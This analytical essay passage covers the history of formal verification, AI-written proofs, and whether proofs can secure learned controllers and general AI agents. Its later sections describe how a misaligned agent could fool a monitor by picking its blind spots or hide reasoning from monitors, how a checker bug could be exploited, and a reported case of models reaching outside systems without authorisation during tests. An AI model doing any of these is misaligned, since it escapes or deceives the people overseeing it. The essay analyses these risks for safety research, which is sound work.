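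Serious work on SACEM began in 1982. The system entered service in 1988, and the railway line reached full capacity in May 1989. The engineers spent 120,000 hours on formal methods to verify 9,000 lines of code, or about 13 hours per line, and this did not reduce the testing needed. The Paris transport operator, RATP, also studied the system for about 18 months before approving it. Few projects could justify this much work, but the alternative to SACEM was to build another railway line.

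SACEM, one of the best-known successes of formal methods in transport, was an override. A driver drove the train, and the computer applied the brakes if the train's speed and position left a predefined safe range. The proof was about this override, which fits the view that proofs about the main controller are unnecessary. However, the main controller was the driver, about whom the engineers could not have proved anything.

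Proving software correct soon became a small job, at least when engineers had designed the software to be proved. For the driverless Line 14 in Paris, completed in 1998, engineers used the B method, in which they write a formal model and refine it in steps until it becomes code. According to a mailing-list post, *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, the project produced 86,000 lines of code and 27,800 statements to prove. Software proved about 92% of them automatically, and people proved the rest in 7.1 person-months. This figure leaves out the work of writing the models, so it isn't comparable with SACEM's 120,000 hours.

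The method then spread within the industry. *Formal Methods in Industry* (ter Beek, Chapman and colleagues) describes a train control system that was analysed with B and operates on about 100 metro lines. The European railway software standard highly recommends formal methods for the two highest safety levels, where dangerous failures must be rarer than testing can demonstrate. But *25 years of formal methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) still lists the need for rare skills as a drawback.

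### Aircraft software and operating systems

*Testing or Formal Verification* (Moy and Ledinot, 2013) reports that aviation projects can spend up to seven times as much on verification as on other development work. Airbus began transferring formal verification from research projects to its avionics software teams in 2001. It replaced some of its tests with "unit proof", in which an engineer writes down what each function requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and a tool tries to prove that the code complies. Airbus used this method on parts of the software for the A380, A400M and A350.

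The aviation standard then in force did not cover unit proof, so Airbus agreed with the certification authorities to use it as an alternative method. The new standard, with its supplement on formal methods, followed in late 2011. Airbus had a reason not to wait, because unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, especially in maintenance. A missing standard therefore does not always stop a company that expects to save money. But Airbus was verifying ordinary code against written requirements, and a proof of that kind would be easier to defend to an authority than a proof about a neural network.

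Dassault Aviation, another aircraft manufacturer, moved more slowly. It has studied formal methods since 1990, according to Ledinot and Pariente, but Moy and Ledinot still describe its work from 2004 onwards as experimental.

Operating systems took longer still. Klein's *Correct OS kernel?* traces attempts to verify them back to the 1970s. The first complete proof for a general-purpose kernel, the core of an operating system, came in July 2009 for a small kernel called seL4. The kernel reached a mass-produced car, the ONVO L60 from the Chinese carmaker NIO, in September 2024. In 2026, Heiser's *seL4* still discussed practical challenges to using it.

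| Field | Idea or first attempts | Project begins | In use | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signalling | 1969 | 1982 | 1988 | More trains without a new line |
| Airbus avionics | 1969 | 2001 | By 2013 | Cost of testing and maintenance |
| Operating-system kernels | 1970s | 2005 | 2024, in a mass-produced car | Research, then demand for secure and safe systems |

By this standard, formal safe RL is not yet late. The first work on shields in RL is nine years old, and nine years after Hoare's method appeared in 1969, engineers had not yet begun applying it to SACEM. But the table includes only fields where formal methods eventually succeeded. A method that will never be useful would also have no adopters after nine years, so the comparison shows only that delay is possible.

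In the railway and Airbus cases, formal methods offered a benefit that someone would pay for. Formal safe RL needs an equivalent, and a chemical plant where every emergency shutdown is expensive might provide one. An override can keep the plant safe by shutting it down, but a learned controller proven never to trigger a shutdown would also protect production.

Regulation can also prompt adoption, but with less lasting effect. Craigen and colleagues describe a secure network gateway that Ford Aerospace built under a contract requiring formal methods. They conclude that the company would apparently not have used them otherwise, and report that it did not adopt them more widely afterwards. If regulators required proofs for learned controllers, they might get the proofs without convincing companies of their value.

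Little hard evidence shows whether formal methods repay their cost. Of the 130 experts in the 2020 survey, 15% considered them immediately profitable, 58.5% profitable in the medium and long term, and 12.3% only in the long term. These are opinions from people who specialise in formal methods. Ter Beek and colleagues know of only one cost-benefit analysis of formal methods that follows EU guidelines.

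### The fall in the cost of proof

The seL4 project kept unusually detailed records of its labor and costs. Klein et al. (2014) report that designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years and proving it correct took 20.5. About nine of those went to general tools and libraries, and eleven to proofs specific to seL4. Writing the abstract specification took only four person-months. The whole project cost $362 per line of code, and the team estimated that a similar kernel would cost $127 per line because they could reuse the tools.

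People using the kernel had found 16 defects in its code before verification began in earnest, and verification found another 144. Many were simple typing errors that could crash the system. But the proof took nine times as much work as the kernel itself, and few companies would pay for that.

AI has since made proofs far easier to produce, most visibly in mathematics. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented the first complete machine-checked proof of the theorem. Dozens of AI agents wrote it in 11 days, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof has 13 million lines in the language Lean and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. The Next Web reports that a mathematician held a five-year grant to do the same job. In a smaller experiment, Anthropic researchers used three personal AI subscriptions to produce, in three days, a machine-checked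 proof of Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

Verification is also getting faster for ordinary software. A talk published by Lean (2026) quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library SymCrypt: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it." The talk also describes a tool Google is designing to let AI agents write low-level code and prove it sound. In another project, a researcher verified the part of the Move programming language that checks how programs share data. Claude repaired broken proofs and handled routine cases in this 39,000-line development, but new proof strategies still required human insight.

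Operating-system kernels allow the closest comparison with the effort that earlier verification took. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* describes a system that combines a language model with conventional proof tools and can prove up to 77.6% of the theorems in a benchmark drawn from seL4. Researchers have also used AI agents to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of code. This took 102 days, including developing the underlying framework, and uncovered 11 bugs.

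None of these programs is a learned controller. The nearest example is Vibecheck, an AI-built network verifier. Using AI made the tool cheaper to build but didn't prove any particular controller safe.

Proofs that take little effort to produce also depend more heavily on the program that checks them. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a bug in Lean, since fixed, that made it accept a bogus proof only a few lines long. An AI agent that keeps trying until the checker accepts its work might find such a bug instead of a proof. Running a second, independently written checker would reduce this risk with little extra effort.

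### If proofs were free

Suppose an engineer could state any claim about a network and a plant model and immediately receive, at no cost, a checked proof if it were true or a counterexample if it were false. The table shows which reasons for not using formal safe RL would remain.

| Reason | Would it remain? |
|---|---|
| Shortage of skills and time for proofs | Mostly not, though someone must still state the theorem |
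| Proofs go out of date | Not after retraining, but still after a change in the plant |
| Networks are too large | No, if proofs really were free for networks of any size |
| Certification rules do not fit | Yes, until an authority decides what a proof can replace |
| Assessors cannot read the proof | Partly, because they still have to judge the theorem and its assumptions |
| Hard limits reduce performance | Partly, because uncertainty about the plant still requires caution |
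| No accurate plant model | Yes |
| No specification for perception | Yes |
| An override is good enough | Yes, and proofs about overrides would be free too |

The seL4 project took 22.7 person-years, but would have taken about 2.7 without the work on proofs and tools. Eliminating the proof work would save less effort in formal safe RL, because much of that work is already automatic. One program computes the shield, and another verifies the network. People do much of their work earlier, when they decide what to include in the plant model and measure its parameters.

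AI could still save labour on some proofs for controllers. For example, an AI agent could propose thousands of candidate barrier functions and a solver could check each one, so engineers would not have to trust the agent. The agent could also write the proofs that connect a check on a network to a claim about the whole system, as in the vancomycin example.

Network size is a different kind of problem. An agent may find a shortcut for a particular network, but it can't remove the worst-case exponential growth in computation. The row in the table therefore assumes that both labour and computation are free. In practice, cheaper proof work mainly helps with networks that today's tools can nearly handle.

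The override row gives the most reason to doubt that easier proofs will lead to formal safe RL. If a proof about a network comes to take a tenth of the effort, a proof about an override probably will too. A company might then put the saved effort into a better override, such as one that intervenes later because its proof uses a more detailed model of the brakes. Proofs would become more common in systems with learned components, though there might still be none about the learned components themselves.

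### Can AI write the model and the specification?

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is short and settled, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its agents had proved the version in Lean's main mathematical library. No library contains a correct statement of what it means for a car to be safe, so an engineer would have no reference to compare an AI's version with.

AI could help engineers write a formal specification. It could turn a requirement in English into several formal versions and show the engineer a situation in which they require different behavior. It could also find cases that the requirement leaves open, such as what a car should do if braking for one pedestrian would make it hit another. This would make the specification easier to write and perhaps more complete, but a person would still have to decide which version was intended. One of the verification specialists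 interviewed by Brugger and colleagues said that specifications are harder to understand than the code, so reviewing many of them could become the step that limits progress.

A second AI could review the first one's work, but it might make the same mistakes. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites a comparison of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, even between models from different companies. Tan also distinguishes between approving a formal version of a requirement and showing that it captures the requirement. An engineer's signature records the approval but doesn't prove that the formal version captures the requirement.

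The plant model often needs measurements that nobody has taken. An AI agent could read the maintenance manuals, list everything that affects how hard a car can brake, fit equations to driving records and design the most informative tests, but someone would still have to brake hard on a wet road with worn tyres. If engineers now spend months choosing the variables and equations and only days on the track, AI could still remove most of the work. Even then, a model that fits all the records may be wrong in conditions they don't cover.

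Tan's case study of a section of aircraft wing shows a similar division of labour. An AI wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and its design passed all 23 automatic checks at the first attempt. Conventional software then calculated the stresses, which looked acceptable, but there was not enough evidence that the results would stay the same if the calculation divided the part into smaller pieces. The workflow therefore did not count the stress criteria as passed and referred them to an engineer. This is a single study by the framework's own author, but it shows how a promising result can remain unproved because nobody has established that the model is accurate enough.

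Perception is harder because engineers lack a definition as well as measurements. They could use a large, accurate vision model to define what a pedestrian looks like, and require the car's smaller network to agree with it on every image in a given set. That specification is exact, but verifying it would involve both networks, and the large one would make this much harder. A proof would also show only that the two networks agree, even where the large one is wrong. Engineers would then need evidence of how often the large model is wrong, which they would probably have to get from tests.

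AI is therefore likely to reduce the effort of building models and writing specifications, but by less than it reduces the effort of proving. This favours plants whose equations are already known and whose sensors measure the relevant quantities directly. If proofs about learned controllers don't appear there, the effort of proving is unlikely to be the reason.

### Observations that would tell them apart

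Different explanations may apply to different systems. Proofs could be infeasible for camera-driven cars, unnecessary in many process plants because of overrides, and delayed in aircraft by slow standards. The observations in the table would be most informative if researchers recorded them separately for each industry.

| Observation | Explanation it would favour |
|---|---|
| Controllers with proofs enter service in simple plants, then spread to harder ones | Late |
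| They enter service in simple plants but spread no further, although proofs keep getting cheaper | Infeasible |
| Simple plants use learned controllers with proved overrides and no proofs about the networks | Unnecessary |
| Teams abandon proofs because they cannot obtain a model or specification | Infeasible |
| Managers cancel proofs that were going well because they see no benefit | Unnecessary |
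| An authority accepts a proof about a network in place of some tests | Late |

Published research does not yet show the growth expected if formal safe reinforcement learning were merely late. Newcomb and Ochoa counted fewer studies in 2024 than in 2023, and entrants in the closed-loop competition solved almost the same problems in 2026 as in 2025. But both records mostly predate the sharp fall in the cost of proofs, and neither covers private work.

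Abandoned projects would be especially informative, but companies have little reason to write about them publicly. A regulator or research funder could collect accounts confidentially and report only why the projects were abandoned, such as the lack of a model, a specification, computing power or a customer.

Cheaper proofs will take time to show any effect. SACEM took six years from the start of serious work to commercial service, so a company that began a similar project in 2026 might finish in about 2032. If no learned controllers with proofs had entered service by 2028, that would be weak evidence for any of the explanations. If there were still none in 2036, even in plants with small networks and reliable models, "unnecessary" would be much more convincing than "late".

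## What this implies for guarantees on general AI agents

A general AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that can carry out many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, searching the web or negotiating with a supplier. Some researchers hope to prove that such agents, or at least their outputs, are safe. Like formal safe RL, their proposals need a specification and a model of the world, so the record of learned controllers is relevant.

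### Proposals for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably safe systems* that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem or do something provably impossible, and that checking a proof takes much less effort than finding one. People could therefore demand a proof from an AI they don't trust, check it with a simple program, and act on the AI's proposal only if the proof is valid. They want software to come with a proof that it meets its specification, and computer hardware to run only software that has one. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not make a sequence without a proof that the sequence is safe for humans.

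They expect that an AI would write this software as ordinary code, or that researchers would extract an algorithm from a trained network by studying its internal computations, a field called mechanistic interpretability. The software would not itself be a neural network, because the inner workings of language models seem too messy to verify. In a small example from the talk *Provably Safe AI*, an automated tool turned a network that had learned to add numbers into a Python program. The researchers then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones absent from the training data.

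Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a broader family of approaches with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world;
- a safety specification, which describes the effects that are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a guarantee that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The world model corresponds to the plant model in formal safe RL, but it has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. The guarantee can be weaker than a full proof, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm or an estimate that approaches such a bound as the verifier does more computation.

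Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing can't provide guarantees for general AI agents. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways around its precautions within a day of its release. An AI system might also recognise a test and behave well only during the test. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. This comparison is a good argument for building models but a weaker one for formal proof, because bridge engineers achieved the improvement with approximate models, measurements and safety margins.

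### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has committed £59 million to a programme based on these ideas, which Dalrymple originally directed. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* describes the original plan from early 2024, which was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. The demonstration was meant to build agreement that companies should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does.

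The programme had separate strands for modelling and proof tools, machine learning, and applications. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (April 2025) reported that nine teams would work on applications.

ARIA then changed course twice. In late 2025 it cancelled the main machine learning competition shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that he would probably not have selected any team, because he now expected general AI models to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this strand to the modelling and proof tools.

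It also cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had assumed high-risk AI might not become openly available, and that rapid progress had proved this wrong. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. A gatekeeper protects the public only if people can't run an equally capable AI without one, so both changes are a problem for the original plan even if the mathematics works.

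By December 2026, ARIA was funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure. The projects' targets range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints so they can keep adjusting their goals, according to *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*.

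The published work on physical applications is at an earlier stage. A team working on drug supply chains has interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the supply process, and begun testing ideas with companies. ARIA has not announced that any AI agent or learned controller is in everyday use under one of its guarantees. The programme runs until the end of 2027, so it is too early to call this a failure.

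For automated control of physical systems, Ammann describes a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for the combined behaviour of all three. This is essentially the Simplex architecture, so a programme founded to bring mathematical guarantees to AI has arrived at a design that control engineers already use, although it would require more proof than most of them do.

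### The case for pessimism

The experience with learned controllers suggests the following argument:

1. A controller for one machine or plant is easier to prove safe than a general agent.
2. Engineers seldom rely on proof to secure even these controllers in the field.
3. General agents have vaguer specifications, no agreed world model and far larger networks.
4. Proof is therefore unlikely to secure general agents soon.

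Doubts about provably safe AI are older than the current proposals. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, who doubted that it was feasible and noted that a revision of physics could make a proof irrelevant. Critics in 2024 raised a more immediate problem. Physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules, and even with such rules, a prover would need accurate data about the world's initial state. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, so the critics were puzzled that leading advocates of proof mostly dismissed them.

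For the DNA synthesis machine, it is easy to specify what a proof is about, because a DNA sequence is a short, exact string of letters. But whether the sequence is harmless depends on what it does inside a living body. *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the knowledge needed to prove that to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Engineers could still prove that the machine correctly checks each order against a list of known dangerous sequences, but that proof would not cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

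### Is a single-purpose controller always easier?

A general agent doing a well-defined task can be easier to check than a specialised controller in a car. When an agent writes a sorting program, the rules of the programming language define exactly what each instruction does, whereas nobody has exact equations for how a worn tyre behaves on a wet road. The comparison in the argument is therefore fair only when the agent's task is as open-ended as the agent.

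Proofs for controllers are rare, but how much that counts against proofs for agents depends on why they are rare. Where an override was good enough, as at Collins, the lack of a proof about the network is weak evidence about whether one was possible. Engineers would also have more reason to attempt a proof for an agent without a good override. Perception engineers, however, lacked a specification, and many tasks for general agents lack one too.

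Advocates of provable safety accept that the slow adoption of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty, but they reply that circumstances are changing, because society will soon face much more powerful adversaries and AI is becoming much better at mathematics. Higher stakes justify spending more on proofs. A proof that reduced the chance of a $100 billion accident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth up to $100 million, which would pay for about 276,000 lines of verified code at seL4's cost of $362 a line.

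Money can pay for proof work and measurements, but it can't settle disagreements about what an agent ought to do. Companies may also be unwilling to pay if their rivals don't have to. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write verified software but considers that approach uncompetitive as a replacement for generally capable AI. *Provably Safe AI* would address this by making it illegal to build highly general AI without at least a quantitative bound on its risk. ARIA's changes of plan suggest that international agreement on such a rule is not close.

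### Larger networks and vaguer requirements

The networks in general agents are much larger than any in the verification competitions. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, over 1,000 times as many as VGG16, the largest image classifier in the 2025 competition. Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify, but a language model's inputs also make verification difficult. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible texts of 1,000 tokens.

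Specifying what a verifier should check is also hard. The robustness properties used for images don't carry over well to text, because adding "not" to an instruction is a small change that should often reverse what the agent does. The agent's actions also change what it reads next, as when it runs a program and receives an error message, so a safety property usually concerns the whole loop of reading and acting.

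Extracting an algorithm from the network would avoid some of this, but language models do far more than add numbers, and two leading research teams have moved away from trying to understand networks completely. In December 2025, Smith reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering in favour of more practical problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, where a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult. These changes don't affect Tegmark and Omohundro's other proposed route, in which an AI writes the code itself.

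AI can now write long proofs, but relying on an AI that nobody fully trusts to supply the world model too is riskier. A proof checker will reject an invalid proof whatever the AI's intentions, but no comparable check can reject a false model of the world. If the AI leaves out the fact that a command also deletes the backups, it could produce a valid proof that no data will be lost. Ammann recognises that as proof becomes automated, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions. ARIA is therefore funding ways to help people inspect them, for example by pointing out hidden assumptions and unusual cases.

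### Proving the output: a firewall

Engineers can avoid most problems with the size of the network by proving something about what the agent produces. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's tools was a verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure. In a simplified version, data arrives in packets, each with a sender and a digital signature, and the firewall has a list L of approved senders. The specification is that for every packet p,

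the firewall passes p if and only if sender(p) is in L and signature(p) is valid.

The work could go as follows:

1. A person writes the specification and the list.
2. The agent writes the firewall program and a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A small proof checker, which does not involve the agent, checks the proof.
4. The computer installs the program only if the proof is valid.

Suppose the agent's program compares only the first eight characters of each address to save time. Tests might miss this if no test address matches an approved one in its first eight characters and differs later. The proof would fail because the specification covers every address. The proof doesn't require anyone to examine the agent's network, and the argument would be the same if the network were ten times larger or the agent were trying to cause harm.

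The specification needs care even here. If it said only that unapproved packets must not pass, a program that blocked everything would meet it. As written, it still allows a program that also sends a copy of every packet to a stranger, so it has to rule out any other output. The proof also assumes that nobody can forge a signature, which cryptographers have good reasons to believe but have not proved. An attacker who hacks an approved sender's computer can still get packets through.

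Evidence from real systems supports this use of proof. In HACMS, a research programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, verified software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on machines that included a manned helicopter. People wrote those proofs, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI could now reduce that effort. The same approach could apply to an agent's plan or control policy, but the proof would need a model of the machine or business that carries it out.

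### Where the output has no specification: advice

Now suppose that a 58-year-old woman with £300,000 in savings asks the same agent whether she should leave her job to look after her father. The answer may be only a page long, but it is unclear what a proof should establish. There are several candidates:

- *Every statement in the advice is true.* The advice could still mislead her by leaving out something important, such as the effect on her pension.
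- *Her savings will last.* If she spends £20,000 a year and her savings grow only with inflation, they last 15 years, until she is 73. The agent can prove this, but she may spend more or live to 95.
- *The advice leaves her no worse off.* Ammann gives a similar form of specification, a limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. Someone would have to define "worse off" in a way that weighs a career against time with her father, and predict what she would have done without the advice.
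- *She will later agree that the advice was good.* An agent could meet this requirement by being persuasive.

Combining these wouldn't solve the problem, because she would still have to decide how much each matters. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is not easy to formalise in general, and suggest using several specifications or a probability distribution over them. This might represent her uncertainty better, but someone still has to choose the distribution.

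An AI agent's advice is harder to test than pedestrian detection. Most people agree on whether a picture shows a pedestrian, so engineers can at least label pictures and run tests. But reasonable people could disagree about whether someone should leave their job, and the consequences may take years to appear. The lack of a specification therefore weakens testing as well as proof. Engineers could still verify a pension calculator that the agent uses, which would prevent some serious mistakes without guaranteeing the advice.

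For many of the tasks people want general agents to do, a formal guarantee can cover only part of the result. An agent that books a business trip can prove that the flights fit the budget and the meeting times, but not that the traveller will like the hotel. A guarantee limited to the budget and timetable is still useful, as long as nobody mistakes it for a guarantee about the whole trip.

### How developers assure agents in 2026

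Developers currently justify the safety of their most capable agents with tests, monitoring and expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is a detailed example. Its argument about misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, has eight main claims. Two of these are that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence includes experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones. The argument is structured as a safety case, but its claims are judgements of likelihood rather than theorems.

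METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

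Unlike a proof about an override, an argument based on limited capabilities weakens as models become more capable. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which covers a different part of the same report, suggests how quickly the margin may shrink. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

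The October review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside reviewers face a more basic difficulty, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies seldom make standardised claims that anyone could cleanly verify. An aviation assessor, by contrast, can at least compare a failure rate with a published requirement.

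Monitoring is also becoming harder. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, so a monitor can check it for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than its predecessor's. Anthropic's interpretability team is therefore working on monitors that inspect a model's internal activity. Some already run in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

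### Overrides for general agents

Developers already use overrides on agents. The safeguards listed in Anthropic's report include classifiers that block actions, reviews of proposed code changes, and isolated environments (sandboxes) that limit what an agent can reach. A code review works much like a Simplex switch. The agent proposes a change, and if a reviewer rejects it, the software stays as it was. This fallback is safe because the change has not taken effect.

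Many other actions have no such fallback. If an agent emails a confidential file to a stranger, stopping the agent won't get the file back. If it is halfway through moving a company's records to a new database, stopping could leave both copies incomplete. An agent that runs part of a power grid needs a conventional controller ready to take over. Nobody has worked out which states are recoverable for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

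One solution is to sort actions by type instead of predicting their effects. The sandbox could let the agent read files and edit copies, but it would hold anything that leaves the computer until a person approves it. Engineers can specify this rule exactly and prove that the software enforces it, without having to define what makes an email harmful. However, waiting for approval would slow the agent down. Ammann writes that agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, so a person who had to approve every outgoing action would soon be the bottleneck.

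Replacing that person with a learned monitor restores the speed, but the monitor then has to recognise harm, which has no exact definition. A misaligned agent might also try to fool its monitor, whereas an F-16 pilot doesn't try to fool the ground-collision system. If a monitor misses 1% of harmful actions and an agent attempts 1,000 of them by accident, about 10 succeed. If the agent has learned to recognise the 1% that the monitor misses, it can choose only those, and all 1,000 succeed. The monitor's average miss rate in testing would be the same in both cases.

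A monitor that works after the fact can't override anything, but it can reveal that a safeguard failed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the environment connected. One case occurred in January 2026, and Anthropic found it only after an August search turned up records that an earlier scan had missed. A later scan of about 481 million records found no further cases of similar severity.

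A verified firewall with an empty list of approved senders and recipients would have stopped this traffic, but only if all of it had to pass through the firewall. If an engineer had connected the test machine to the internet by another route, the models would still have got out even though the proof was correct. Someone would have had to check the connections, which is a much smaller job than predicting what the models would do online.
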